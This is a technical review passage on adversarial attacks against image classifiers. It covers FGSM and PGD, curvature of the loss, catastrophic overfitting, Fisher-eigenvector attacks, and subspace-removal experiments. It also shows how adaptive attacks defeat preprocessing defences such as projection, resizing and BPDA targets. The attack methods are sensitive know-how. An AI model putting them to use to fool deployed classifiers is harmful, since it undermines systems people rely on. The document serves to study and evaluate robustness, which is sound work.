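An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so curvature can affect its steps only by changing those signs. In the two-coordinate example, both entries stay positive along the whole path, so every step moves both coordinates equally. The curved axis keeps a 50% share of the perturbation, and PGD ends at the same corner of the ℓ∞ ball as FGSM. Unlike an ℓ2 attack, an ℓ∞ attack therefore doesn't concentrate its budget on the most curved coordinates.

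The signs matter when the curved direction is spread over several coordinates. Suppose g = (0.2, −0.1) and the loss has a second derivative of 20 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and zero at right angles to it. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the image by (0.1, −0.1). This perturbation has no component along the diagonal, so the loss rises by only 0.03. PGD started from the original image reaches the same perturbation and stays there.

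Starting from a random point usually keeps the attack from getting stuck. At (0.01, 0.02), for example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). Both components are positive, so the attack ends at (0.1, 0.1), where the loss has risen by 0.21. About one random start in seven is too close to the other diagonal and still gets stuck. The chance that three restarts all fail is about 0.3%.

Real images have thousands of coordinates, so matching the signs of a curved direction can have a large effect. If a perturbation uses its full budget on every coordinate, its signs determine how much of its squared length lies along a given eigenvector. When the eigenvector's entries look like draws from a normal distribution, matching signs give a share of 2/π, or 64%. Random signs give an expected share of 1/3,072 on CIFAR-10. If the eigenvector is instead spread equally over only 30 coordinates, matching signs give a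 share of at most 1%.

An attacker doesn't need the correct sign for every gradient entry. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* cites earlier findings that getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of entries is enough for a success rate above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### The gap between one step and many

If the gradient is the same everywhere within an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM finds the best perturbation and PGD can't improve on it. A gap between the two therefore means that the gradient's signs change within the budget. Since a perturbation r changes the gradient by roughly Hr, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, a large gap indicates that the loss curves within the budget.

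Besides FGSM and 20-step PGD, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a seven-step PGD attack and a version of DeepFool for ℓ∞ budgets on their CIFAR-10 network, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
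| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, FGSM and the longest attack differ by 37.8 percentage points, and seven steps are enough to cover 37.5 of them. This fits the two-coordinate example, where the attack needed only a few new gradients to turn. After fine-tuning, FGSM and the longest attack differ by 4.1 points.

With two classes, the network's confidence can't create the gap, which is an advantage over eigenvalues measured at the image. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇s, where s is the logit difference and p is the probability of the true class. Confidence changes the gradient's length but not the signs of its entries, so only a change in the direction of ∇s can produce a gap. With more classes, the gradient is a weighted sum of logit-difference gradients, one for each wrong class. The weights shift as the image changes, so the signs can change even if every logit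 is linear.

A small gap between FGSM and PGD is weaker evidence of low curvature. In the two-coordinate example, FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD do equally well despite a second derivative of 20. The gap is also small when both attacks succeed on nearly every image, or when both fail because the computed gradients are zero.

### Networks trained against a single step

The widest gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy appear in networks trained on FGSM examples to save computation. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD can fall to nearly zero within a few passes over the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumps and sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

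*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features (2022)* found that curvature rises rapidly together with FGSM accuracy. At the end of training, the FGSM-trained network's loss was 100 times as curved as a PGD-trained network's. The network relied heavily on artificial features added to the images. After catastrophic overfitting, FGSM perturbations no longer aligned with these features, although an effective attack would be expected to target them.

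Training thus rewards the network for curving its loss so that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss a full step away. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) tested a collapsed network with steps of different lengths along the FGSM direction. The network, trained with a budget of 8/255, had high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It had learned to resist perturbations of roughly the trained length but remained vulnerable at points closer to the image. PGD can stop at these points because it takes shorter steps.

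The SORA method adjusts the step length during training. It computes v, the ratio of the slope along the sign direction at the end of a step to the slope at the start. The next step then has a maximum length of α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap. On a quadratic loss, the loss peaks at exactly this distance if the two slopes are measured α₀ apart. With α₀ = 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 puts the peak at 16/255, and a ratio of −1 puts it at 4/255. A ratio of 1 or more means the slope isn't falling, so SORA uses the cap. In practice, v is a running average over batches, so the step length adapts to typical curvature rather than to the curvature for each image.

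### Attacks that compute a curved direction

An attacker can also search for a curved direction explicitly. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, take one step along the top eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix F, the direction in which a tiny step changes the predicted probabilities most:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every possible label, not only the true one.
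2. Start from a random vector and run power iteration with F, which needs only dot products with these gradients.
3. Scale the resulting eigenvector to the budget.
4. Check the loss, and reverse the perturbation if the loss has not risen.

The last step is necessary because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. In a piecewise-linear network, F equals the input Hessian of the loss, so this attack moves the input in the direction where the loss curves most.

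On CIFAR-10, power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 seconds for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, it took 48 seconds because there are a thousand classes. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to about 3 seconds by sampling labels according to their predicted probabilities, using about a fifth as many samples as there are classes.

With two classes, the attack is a single ℓ2 gradient step, because F is a multiple of ∇s∇sᵀ, whose top eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the loss. With many classes, the most curved direction is still close to the gradient when the prediction is confident and correct. We therefore expect the two attacks to differ mainly when several classes have substantial probability.

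Tron and colleagues' two-step attack uses part of the budget to move along the top eigenvector at the image, then recomputes F and follows its new top eigenvector. They first tested it on a network with eight hidden neurons that had learned the XOR function of two inputs, and they used 60% of the budget for the first step. Over the whole input square, the two-step attack's success rate was at most about half a percentage point higher than the one-step attack's. Near the centre, where the eigenvector turns fastest, the advantage was almost one percentage point.

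This network outputs a single probability, so F has only one curved direction, which is parallel to the gradient. The XOR comparison therefore measures the benefit of recomputing the gradient, like the comparison between FGSM and PGD. In the two-coordinate example, splitting a budget of 0.25 into steps of 0.15 and 0.10 raises the loss by 0.49, compared with 0.38 for one step and 0.63 for three PGD steps.

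Tron and colleagues found that the second step also helped on MNIST, most clearly at intermediate budgets. With small budgets, the eigenvector barely turns, so the one-step and two-step attacks perform similarly. With large ones, the local approximation breaks down and much of the advantage disappears. Their baseline is the one-step attack, so the results don't show that Fisher eigenvectors work better than an equal number of ordinary PGD steps.

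### Curvature along a hard-label attack

Even an attacker without gradients, who sees only the predicted class (a hard-label attack), may pass through curved regions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) describes an attack of this kind that starts with a pattern of plus and minus signs, flips blocks of them, and keeps a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. It searches by trial and error for the kind of sign pattern that ℓ∞ PGD gets from gradients.

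On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack's intermediate points had higher average curvature than those of an earlier attack, ADBA, and its perturbations shrank faster. The paper attributes the faster progress to the higher curvature. However, its own figures for different starting points on ResNet-50 show only a loose relationship. Here, curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, and distance is the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

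| Starting direction | Mean curvature | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| New attack, based on image frequencies | 68,502 | 0.078 |
| New attack, random coloured squares | 58,308 | 0.091 |
| Gaussian noise | 58,736 | 0.363 |
| RayS, an earlier attack | 58,167 | 0.518 |
| ADBA | 39,408 | 0.354 |

The three middle rows have almost the same curvature, but their distances differ by a factor of more than five. The paper also describes RayS and ADBA as starting from the same direction, with every sign positive, but doesn't explain why their figures differ.

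Differences in slope may partly explain the differences in curvature. These points lie close to the decision boundary, where the largest eigenvalue for two classes in a piecewise-linear network is about ‖∇s‖²/4. A logit difference 1.3 times as steep would therefore account for the 1.7-fold difference in curvature between the first and last rows. Steeper logits could also explain why an attack makes faster progress.

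### What to record along an attack

Robust accuracy doesn't show how an attack reached its result. Four measurements at each step give a fuller picture.

The first is the loss, ideally with the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The margin leaves out the softmax, so high confidence doesn't flatten it, and it is zero at the decision boundary. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) plotted the margin for CIFAR-10 images along the directions of three attacks with different objectives. It fell steeply in all three directions, and in some the network misclassified the image after each colour value changed by less than one shade. The boundary was much further away in random directions. The researchers computed the attack directions from gradients at the original image, so the plots show how close the boundary is in steep directions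 but not how an attack changes direction along the way.

The cosine between successive gradients measures this turning. For a short step of length α in direction v, Teymourian and colleagues show that

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. The formula shows two reasons why the cosine is not a direct measure of curvature. Curvature along the gradient doesn't affect it, which is why it returns to nearly 1 in the two-coordinate example even though the curvature never changes. The gradient's length also matters, so a low cosine can result from a very small gradient as well as from high curvature.

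The approximation is accurate only when the step is much shorter than ‖g‖/‖Hv‖, which is 0.02 in that example. At a step of 0.05, it gives 1.56 for the first step, about ten times the true value of 0.16. The measured cosine is still useful at such distances. In one FGSM training run, Teymourian and colleagues saw it begin to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Measuring the cosine in that setting takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates both gradients.

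One can test whether an attack uses curved directions by measuring the share of the perturbation's squared length that lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors of the input Hessian. For a random perturbation, the expected share is k/d, where d is the number of input values. It is best to measure the share for each step as well as for the whole perturbation, because the whole includes earlier steps and so its share changes more slowly. If the attack starts from a random point, one should subtract that starting displacement, which can be more than half as long as the final perturbation. Eigenvectors computed at the original image show whether the attack uses the curvature there, while eigenvectors recomputed along the path also capture curvature at later points.

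Jetley, Lord and Torr made similar measurements on finished perturbations in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). They projected perturbations from FGSM, DeepFool and a universal attack onto subspaces ordered by the curvature of the decision boundary. The directions of high boundary curvature matched those that the gradient-based attacks exploited. FGSM computes only one gradient, so part of this overlap must already exist in the gradient at the original image. Measuring how much of the perturbation lies in high-curvature directions after each step would separate that part from the overlap an iterative attack adds as it turns towards curved directions.

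The fourth measurement is the step at which the prediction first becomes wrong. It depends on the step length and the starting point, so it can be compared only between attacks with the same settings. Images that the network classifies correctly at every step need a separate category, because counting them as failures at the last step would make a robust network look like one that fails late.

### A comparison on Fashion-MNIST

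In August 2026, Durgule examined how well such measurements distinguish networks of different robustness, using three versions of a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. One was trained only on clean images. The other two were trained on a mix of clean images and PGD examples, with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
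|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD examples, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded a single 20-step PGD attack on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness.

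The comparison doesn't support this conclusion well, because the published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, so we would expect similar losses.

The gradient alignment of the two networks differed widely, although the abstract also describes it as similar. The average cosine at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 had less stable gradients but was more robust at the larger budget, which is a counterexample to reading a high cosine as a sign of robustness. Durgule suggests that the attack first explores a flatter loss surface before it finds a dominant direction. This fits the formula above, since a very short gradient can turn through a large angle even when curvature is low.

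Durgule finds that the attack step at which an image is first misclassified distinguishes the networks best. The clean-trained network usually failed at the first update. The network trained at 0.1 failed at various steps, while many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at 0.2. But the accuracy figures imply that about 85% of initially correct images survive on the 0.1 network and 89% on the 0.2 network, even against a stronger attack with three restarts. The difference in timing between these two networks can therefore involve only a small share of the images.

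The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and it doesn't use AutoAttack to check the robust accuracies. Durgule also recorded attacks with a budget of 0.2 but based the main analysis on attacks with a budget of 0.1. Loss curves at 0.2 would be a fairer test, because the two networks differ in robustness at that budget.

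## Removing high-curvature directions and measuring what the attack loses

Adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in directions where the loss or the decision boundary curves. This overlap doesn't show how much an attack depends on those directions, because the rest of the perturbation might be enough to cause the error. A more direct test is to remove those directions and measure how much worse the attack does.

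### Three ways to remove a subspace

Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so that QQᵀr is the part of a perturbation r inside it. Researchers can remove the subspace at three different points:

- They can subtract its component from a finished perturbation, which gives r′ = (I − QQᵀ)r, and check whether the network still misclassifies x + r′. This measures how much that particular perturbation depends on the subspace.
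- They can rerun the attack and remove the subspace from every gradient, which measures how well an attacker can do without it. Multiplying each gradient by QQᵀ instead confines the attack to the subspace.
- They can project the image before it enters the network. This makes a new classifier, f((I − QQᵀ)x), which may also give different answers on clean images. The test measures how much the network needs the subspace to classify images.

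The results can differ widely. In the two-coordinate example, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 raised the loss by 0.63, and removing the curved axis from the finished perturbation reduced the rise to 0.016. Rerunning the attack without the curved axis would use the whole budget on the flat axis and raise the loss by 0.05. With a budget of 2.5, the rerun attack would cause an error. Projecting the input would also move the clean image, so the outcome would depend on the loss at the image's new position.

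### Losing length and losing direction

Removing high-curvature directions also shortens the perturbation, which accounts for some of the attack's lost effect. Suppose 30 high-curvature directions, out of 3,072 input directions, contain 60% of a perturbation's squared length, compared with about 1% for 30 random directions. Removing those 30 high-curvature directions leaves 40% of the squared length, so the new perturbation is √0.4 ≈ 63% as long as the original.

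If the loss is linear, we can calculate how much. The best ℓ2 perturbation is then parallel to the gradient, and the following share of its effect remains:

| Change to the attack | Remaining rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Remove 30 random directions | 99% |
| Shorten to 63% of the length, same direction | 63% |
| Remove the 30 directions from the finished perturbation | 40% |
| Rerun the attack without the 30 directions, full budget | 63% |

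Removing a subspace can take away 60% of an attack's effect even when the loss has no curvature. A large drop is therefore evidence that the attack relied on the subspace, but not that curvature made the subspace useful.

A perturbation's length can matter even more when the loss is curved. In the two-coordinate example, removing the high-curvature direction from the PGD perturbation reduces the rise in the loss from 0.63 to 0.016. Shortening the original perturbation to the same length, without changing its direction, reduces the rise to about 0.07, so length alone accounts for about 90% of the drop.

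### Controls

Four controls make a removal experiment easier to interpret:

- Remove a random subspace of the same dimension. This is a weak control by itself, because removing 30 random directions shortens a CIFAR-10 perturbation by only 0.5%.
- Shorten the original perturbation to the length of r′ and compare the two. Any remaining difference comes from direction.
- After an input projection, measure clean accuracy again, and count attack success only among images that the new classifier gets right. Otherwise, errors caused by the projection look like successful attacks.
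- Estimate the directions on one set of images and test them on another. Any 30 perturbations lie entirely within a subspace of at most 30 dimensions, even if they are pure noise, so a subspace fitted to the tested perturbations will always seem important.

Clipping pixels to their allowed range can also bring back a removed direction. Suppose the removed direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the remaining perturbation is (a, −a), with a positive. If the first pixel is already at its maximum, clipping turns the perturbation into (0, −a), and half of its squared length now lies along the removed direction. Taking the sign of a projected gradient, as an ℓ∞ attack does, can do the same. Rescaling the gradient, as an ℓ2 attack does, avoids the sign problem because it keeps the gradient's direction.

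### Attacks inside a random subspace

To judge an attack confined to a subspace, we need to know how well it would do in a random subspace of the same dimension. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* ran PGD in random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that success under an ℓ2 budget ε depends almost entirely on ε√(k/d), where k is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the input.

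They derive this from a linear classifier with weights w. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation inside it that reaches the boundary has length

|wᵀx + b| / ‖Uᵀw‖

A random k-dimensional subspace captures about √(k/d) of the length of w, so an attacker confined to it needs a budget √(d/k) times as large. For 30 random directions on CIFAR-10, that is about ten times as large. For an ℓ∞ attack that can change only k randomly chosen input values, the factor is d/k, or about 102. If a confined attack needs a much smaller budget than this, its subspace is better for the attacker than a random one.

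On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success of the ℓ∞ attack dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input values. (Their success rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack, so they don't start at zero.)

With some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the edge of its perturbation budget ε, which would make the confinement look more damaging to the attack than it was. The tests therefore used an ℓ2 step of 2ε/√T for an attack with T steps, or about 0.45ε for 20 steps.

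*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives the same factor of √(k/d) for the share of the gradient in a random subspace. It also states that if a subspace is perpendicular to the classifier's gradient, no perturbation inside it can bring the image closer to the boundary. This holds for a flat boundary but can fail for a curved one. In the earlier example, where the image is inside a circular boundary of radius 2 and at distance 1 from it, moving the image 1.75 at right angles to the gradient takes it across.

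### Removing an attack's own best directions

The search for perpendicular adversarial directions by Paiton and colleagues is also a removal experiment, because each new search has to avoid the directions already found. The table gives the share of initially correct images that change label on the standard networks, at ℓ2 distances chosen so that both columns start at 98%:

| Directions already removed | CIFAR-10, within 0.25 | MNIST, within 2 |
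|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 94% | 51% |
| 3 | 93% | 27% |
| 4 | 92% | 15% |

Removing four directions barely weakens the attack on CIFAR-10 but stops most attacks on MNIST. Part of the difference may come from the limits on pixel values, which leave an attacker less room to change the image on MNIST. The optimiser can also miss shorter perturbations, so a better attack might succeed more often on either dataset.

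These subspaces come from the attack and differ from image to image. They show how many alternatives an attacker has, but the experiment doesn't test whether high-curvature directions are especially important.

### Projecting images onto curved and flat directions

Fawzi and colleagues found 200 shared curved directions on CIFAR-10. For LeNet, these directions account for 41% of the squared length of adversarial perturbations, but only about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two random images. With 200 random directions, either share would be about 6.5% on average. Deleting the shared directions might therefore hurt attacks a lot and classification very little.

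Jetley, Lord and Torr tested how much networks rely on such directions in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. For each class c, they chose directions as follows:

1. Take images that the network assigns to other classes, and use DeepFool to move each one to its boundary with class c.
2. At each boundary point, use finite differences to estimate products with the Hessian of the difference between class c's logit and the original class's logit.
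3. Average the Hessians over the images and compute the eigenvectors.
4. Select the d eigenvectors with the most positive eigenvalues, the most negative ones or the ones closest to zero.

They then combined the chosen directions from all classes into one subspace and projected every image onto it with QQᵀ, so the network received only the part of the image inside the subspace. With ten classes and d = 30, this subspace has up to 300 dimensions.

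The network often kept most of its accuracy when the images contained only a fairly small number of the most curved directions. The flattest directions were much less useful. Whether the curved directions had positive or negative eigenvalues made little difference. With only the most curved directions, training and test accuracy were nearly the same, and the gap between them appeared as less curved directions were added. The network's reliance on the curved directions is therefore not ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns patterns that don't carry over to new images.

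This result is compatible with the small image differences that Fawzi and colleagues measured. A network can respond strongly to a component that varies little between images, and that strong response also makes the component useful to an attacker. Researchers therefore have to measure clean accuracy after a projection, because they can't reliably infer it from the amount of image content removed.

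Moving an image along a positively curved direction for class c pushed it into that class, usually whether it moved forward or backward. In one example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog. The shape of the response hardly depended on the original image. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range.

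### Where the attacks lie

Jetley and colleagues found that the subspaces that preserved more classification accuracy also contained more of the DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations. They got similar results for saliency maps, which are gradients of a class score with respect to the image. To measure how much of a vector lies in a subspace, they divided the length of its projection onto the subspace by its full length. By this measure, even random noise would score 31% in a 300-dimensional subspace, although only 10% of its squared length would lie there.

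The way they chose the directions may exaggerate the overlap. To save computation, they didn't project the Hessians onto the tangent directions of the boundary. The eigenvectors can therefore point partly along the boundary's normals, which are the directions of the smallest adversarial perturbations.

They also found that they didn't need the Hessian to get these results. They put many DeepFool perturbations into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the perturbations lies along each. Projecting images onto the leading directions produced the same trends in accuracy as projecting them onto the most curved ones. Each DeepFool step uses only first derivatives, so the experiments can't separate the role of curvature from that of slope.

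The confined attack used these DeepFool directions rather than the eigenvectors of the averaged Hessians. At every step of DeepFool, it projected the gradients onto the chosen subspace and then solved for the shortest perturbation as usual. It needed only small perturbations in subspaces useful for classification and much larger ones elsewhere.

They point out that the required perturbation shrinks as the subspace captures more of the image. This is partly inevitable, because adding directions to a subspace can never reduce how much of the image it captures or lengthen the shortest perturbation inside it. Comparing leading and trailing directions at the same dimension is more informative, but the leading directions still have an advantage because they come from DeepFool's own perturbations. Testing them on separate images is therefore particularly important.

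### Does removal have to cost accuracy?

Jetley and colleagues argue that the network classifies images by responding to components in certain directions, and that it responds the same way whether a component comes from the photographed object or an attacker. Suppressing the response weakens the attack but also removes information the network uses to classify images. If the network still classifies well afterwards, it must be using other directions, and an attacker can use those too. Resizing images also discards some directions, and in their tests this reduced accuracy too.

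Classification and vulnerability can depend on the same directions even without curvature, as in a linear classifier, whose boundaries are all flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with L classes, the normals to these boundaries span a subspace of L − 1 dimensions. With ten classes, a perturbation has no effect on the decision once those nine directions are removed from it. Removing them from the images gives every image the same label, so accuracy falls to chance.

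Removing a direction doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier uses the score 50x₁ + x₂, and the images of the two classes cluster tightly around (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, −5). An image at (0.1, 5) has a score of 10 but lies only 0.2 from the boundary, because the score is so steep along x₁. If we delete x₁ from every input, the score falls to 5, but the distance to the boundary rises to 5. The new classifier still classifies every image correctly, and the attacker needs a perturbation 25 times as long.

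This works because x₂ separates the classes by a wide margin and the classifier already uses it. The projections by Jetley and colleagues are evidence that their image classifiers had no comparable set of safer directions to use instead. Their conclusion about accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about networks with fixed weights, since retraining can change which directions a network uses and how strongly it responds to them.

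### Removing seven directions on MNIST

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, removed a much smaller subspace from finished perturbations. They find its directions from the way ReLU acts on each layer. For example, ReLU turns z = (3, −4) into (3, 0), which is the same as removing the component of z along v = (0, 1). In general, if v is the unit vector along the negative part of z, then

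ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

Each ReLU layer therefore gives one vector v. To turn it into an input direction, Johnson and Rim multiply it by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones, leaving out the ReLUs in between. Their convolutional network has three ordinary ReLU layers and two max-pooling layers, and they rewrite each max-pooling layer exactly as two ReLU layers. This gives seven directions for each image in a 784-dimensional input space.

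The experiment tests whether attacks depend on a few sensitive directions. The loss may or may not curve along these directions, since they are not eigenvectors of the input Hessian and the paper doesn't measure curvature along them. One advantage is that the directions come only from the weights and the clean image, so they can't be fitted to the perturbations.

Johnson and Rim attacked the network with AutoAttack, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the image's ℓ2 length. They then removed the component inside the seven-dimensional subspace and kept the rest:

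| Perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Original | 28.01% |
| Random seven-dimensional subspace removed | 25.42% |
| Householder directions removed | 9.20% |

The random figure is the median of five trials, which ranged from 25.34% to 25.45%. (The printed formula clips the perturbation to the range from 0 to 1, which would delete every negative change. The high success rate after random removal suggests that they actually clipped the perturbed image.)

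Removing the seven Householder directions corrected about two thirds of the errors, compared with 9% for random directions, so the attack depends more on the Householder directions.

However, the 9% is surprisingly high, since removing seven random directions shortens a perturbation by less than 0.5%. Many of the perturbations probably end just beyond the boundary, where almost any change can move the image back across it. A comparison with equally short perturbations is therefore essential, but Johnson and Rim don't report one.

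Results at other budgets indicate how much of the drop in AutoAttack's success could come from shorter perturbations. Reducing the budget from 10% to 7.5% of the image's length lowered the attack's success from 28.01% to 11.08%, and a budget of about 7% would bring it to roughly the 9.20% seen after removal. If the seven Householder directions hold half of a typical perturbation's squared length, removing them shortens it by 29%, from 10% of the image's length to about 7%, which could account for the whole drop. Half would be a remarkable share, because seven random directions would hold only about 0.9% on average.

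### Attacking along the seven directions

Johnson and Rim also used the seven directions to attack the network. They moved each image forwards and backwards along each direction, at six step lengths from 0.5 to 3 times the budget, and checked whether the label changed. They report a total success rate of 7.79%, compared with a median of 1.88% for random vectors.

The two figures support the claim that the directions are unusually sensitive, but the attack is much weaker than AutoAttack, even though most of its steps exceed the budget. It succeeded on 0.64% of images at exactly the budget and on 0.44% at half the budget. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% without exceeding the budget.

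The total of 7.79% equals the sum of the success rates at the six step lengths. It is the share of distinct images changed only if each rate excludes images that a shorter step had already changed. If some images were counted at more than one step length, the true share could be as low as 3.03%, the rate for the longest step. The comparison with random vectors may still be fair if Johnson and Rim added up both totals the same way.

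Moving along one direction at a time can also miss perturbations that combine several of the seven. Confining a PGD attack to their span would measure how much an attacker can do using only those directions, and confining AutoAttack to the other 777 dimensions would measure how much is still possible when they are unavailable. AutoAttack could then succeed more often than the 9.20% suggests, because it could use its full perturbation budget in the remaining directions.

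## Attacking a network through its projection step

Subspace removal becomes a defence if the network projects every image before classifying it. The deployed classifier is then f(Px), where P = I − QQᵀ deletes the chosen directions. The easiest test is to attack the original network f, project the finished adversarial images and count the errors. This is a transfer test, because the attacker designs the perturbation for f and tries it on f(Px). An attacker who knows about the projection would instead attack f(Px) directly.

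### The gradient of the deployed classifier

By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ(Px) with respect to x is

Pᵀ∇ℓ(Px)

The network computes its gradient at the projected image instead of at x, and multiplying by Pᵀ deletes any component in the removed directions. Every ℓ2 step therefore stays in the retained directions, so the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget there. The projection can't undo this perturbation, because P leaves vectors in the retained subspace unchanged.

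Suppose f is a linear two-class classifier and the projection doesn't change the clean image's score. As in the earlier example with 30 removed directions, 40% of the squared length of the best perturbation survives the projection. The attacker can use a perturbation twice as long as the shortest one that fools the original network. A transferred perturbation of that length produces only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the required change in score, so the network still classifies the image correctly. A perturbation of the same length along the projected gradient produces 2 × √0.4 ≈ 1.26 times the required change and causes an error. Removing the directions makes the shortest successful perturbation 1.6 times as long, but the transfer test would suggest 2.5 times.

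Under an ℓ∞ budget, taking the signs of Pᵀ∇ℓ(Px) can reintroduce a component along a direction that P removes. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the budget limits each coordinate separately.

The input Hessian of the deployed classifier is PᵀHP, with H computed at Px. The projection makes it zero along the removed directions, so lower curvature after removal is not evidence of robustness. The loss may still curve in other directions, and PGD can move in those directions as it recomputes the gradient.

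### Resizing ImageNet images

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr tested a simple way of discarding directions. They shrank each image and enlarged it again before passing it to AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier with inputs of 227 pixels a side. They used DeepFool to make perturbations for the network without the resizing step, and then multiplied them by factors of up to ten. The table shows clean accuracy and the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes, for 2,000 random test images:

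| Reduced size (pixels a side) | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

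Resizing images stops many of DeepFool's perturbations at their original length, but making the perturbations longer restores most of their effect. Reducing images to 100 pixels a side lowers the fooling rate of the original perturbations from 100% to 41.65%, and lowers accuracy by 9.65 percentage points. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so even a small loss of length can move an image back across it. At 200 pixels a side, the perturbations keep 83% of their average length, but two thirds of them fail. Judging by the reported lengths, a perturbation ten times as long still changes each colour value by only about 1.6 shades on average before resizing.

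Oddly, the fooling rate at the original length rises as the images get smaller. One likely reason is that resizing alone changes some predicted labels. At 100 pixels, the drop in accuracy means that at least 9.65% of images changed label without any attack, and the published definition of the fooling rate doesn't make clear whether these images count.

The longer perturbations are still a transfer attack, and part of their length comes from detail that resizing deletes. To attack the directions that survive resizing, Jetley and colleagues shrank the DeepFool perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels a side and ran their confined version of DeepFool in the directions that the shrunken perturbations span. They compare this to a white-box attack on the network including its resizing step, and report that it is as effective as the attack on the original network.

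They published these results as curves, without a matched comparison of perturbation lengths. At 100 pixels, resizing keeps 59% of a perturbation's average length. If resizing acted like P in the linear example, a direct attack would therefore need perturbations about 1.7 times as long as before, and a transferred one about 2.8 times. Resizing may thus offer some protection, but much less than the transferred attack suggests. (Unlike P, the resizing operation generally differs from its transpose, so an exact attack has to use Pᵀ in the gradient.)

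### Other kinds of projection

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences and found a stronger attack on every one. One defence, meant to stop attackers who change a small number of pixels, reconstructs an approximate image from only the largest frequency components of the original. Its developers had tested it only with adversarial images made for the undefended network, and claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. This claim was already implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

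Tramèr and colleagues wrote the projection as a differentiable first layer and ran a standard attack on the whole classifier. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended network, so the projection provided essentially no protection.

Some preprocessing steps, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack networks that use such steps. The attacker runs the real preprocessing step to compute the loss, but replaces it with a similar differentiable function, often the identity, to compute the gradient. For a fixed linear projection P, the exact gradient is better, because using the identity would leave out Pᵀ and an ℓ2 attacker would use part of the perturbation budget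 on directions that P removes.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack reduced this to 9%.

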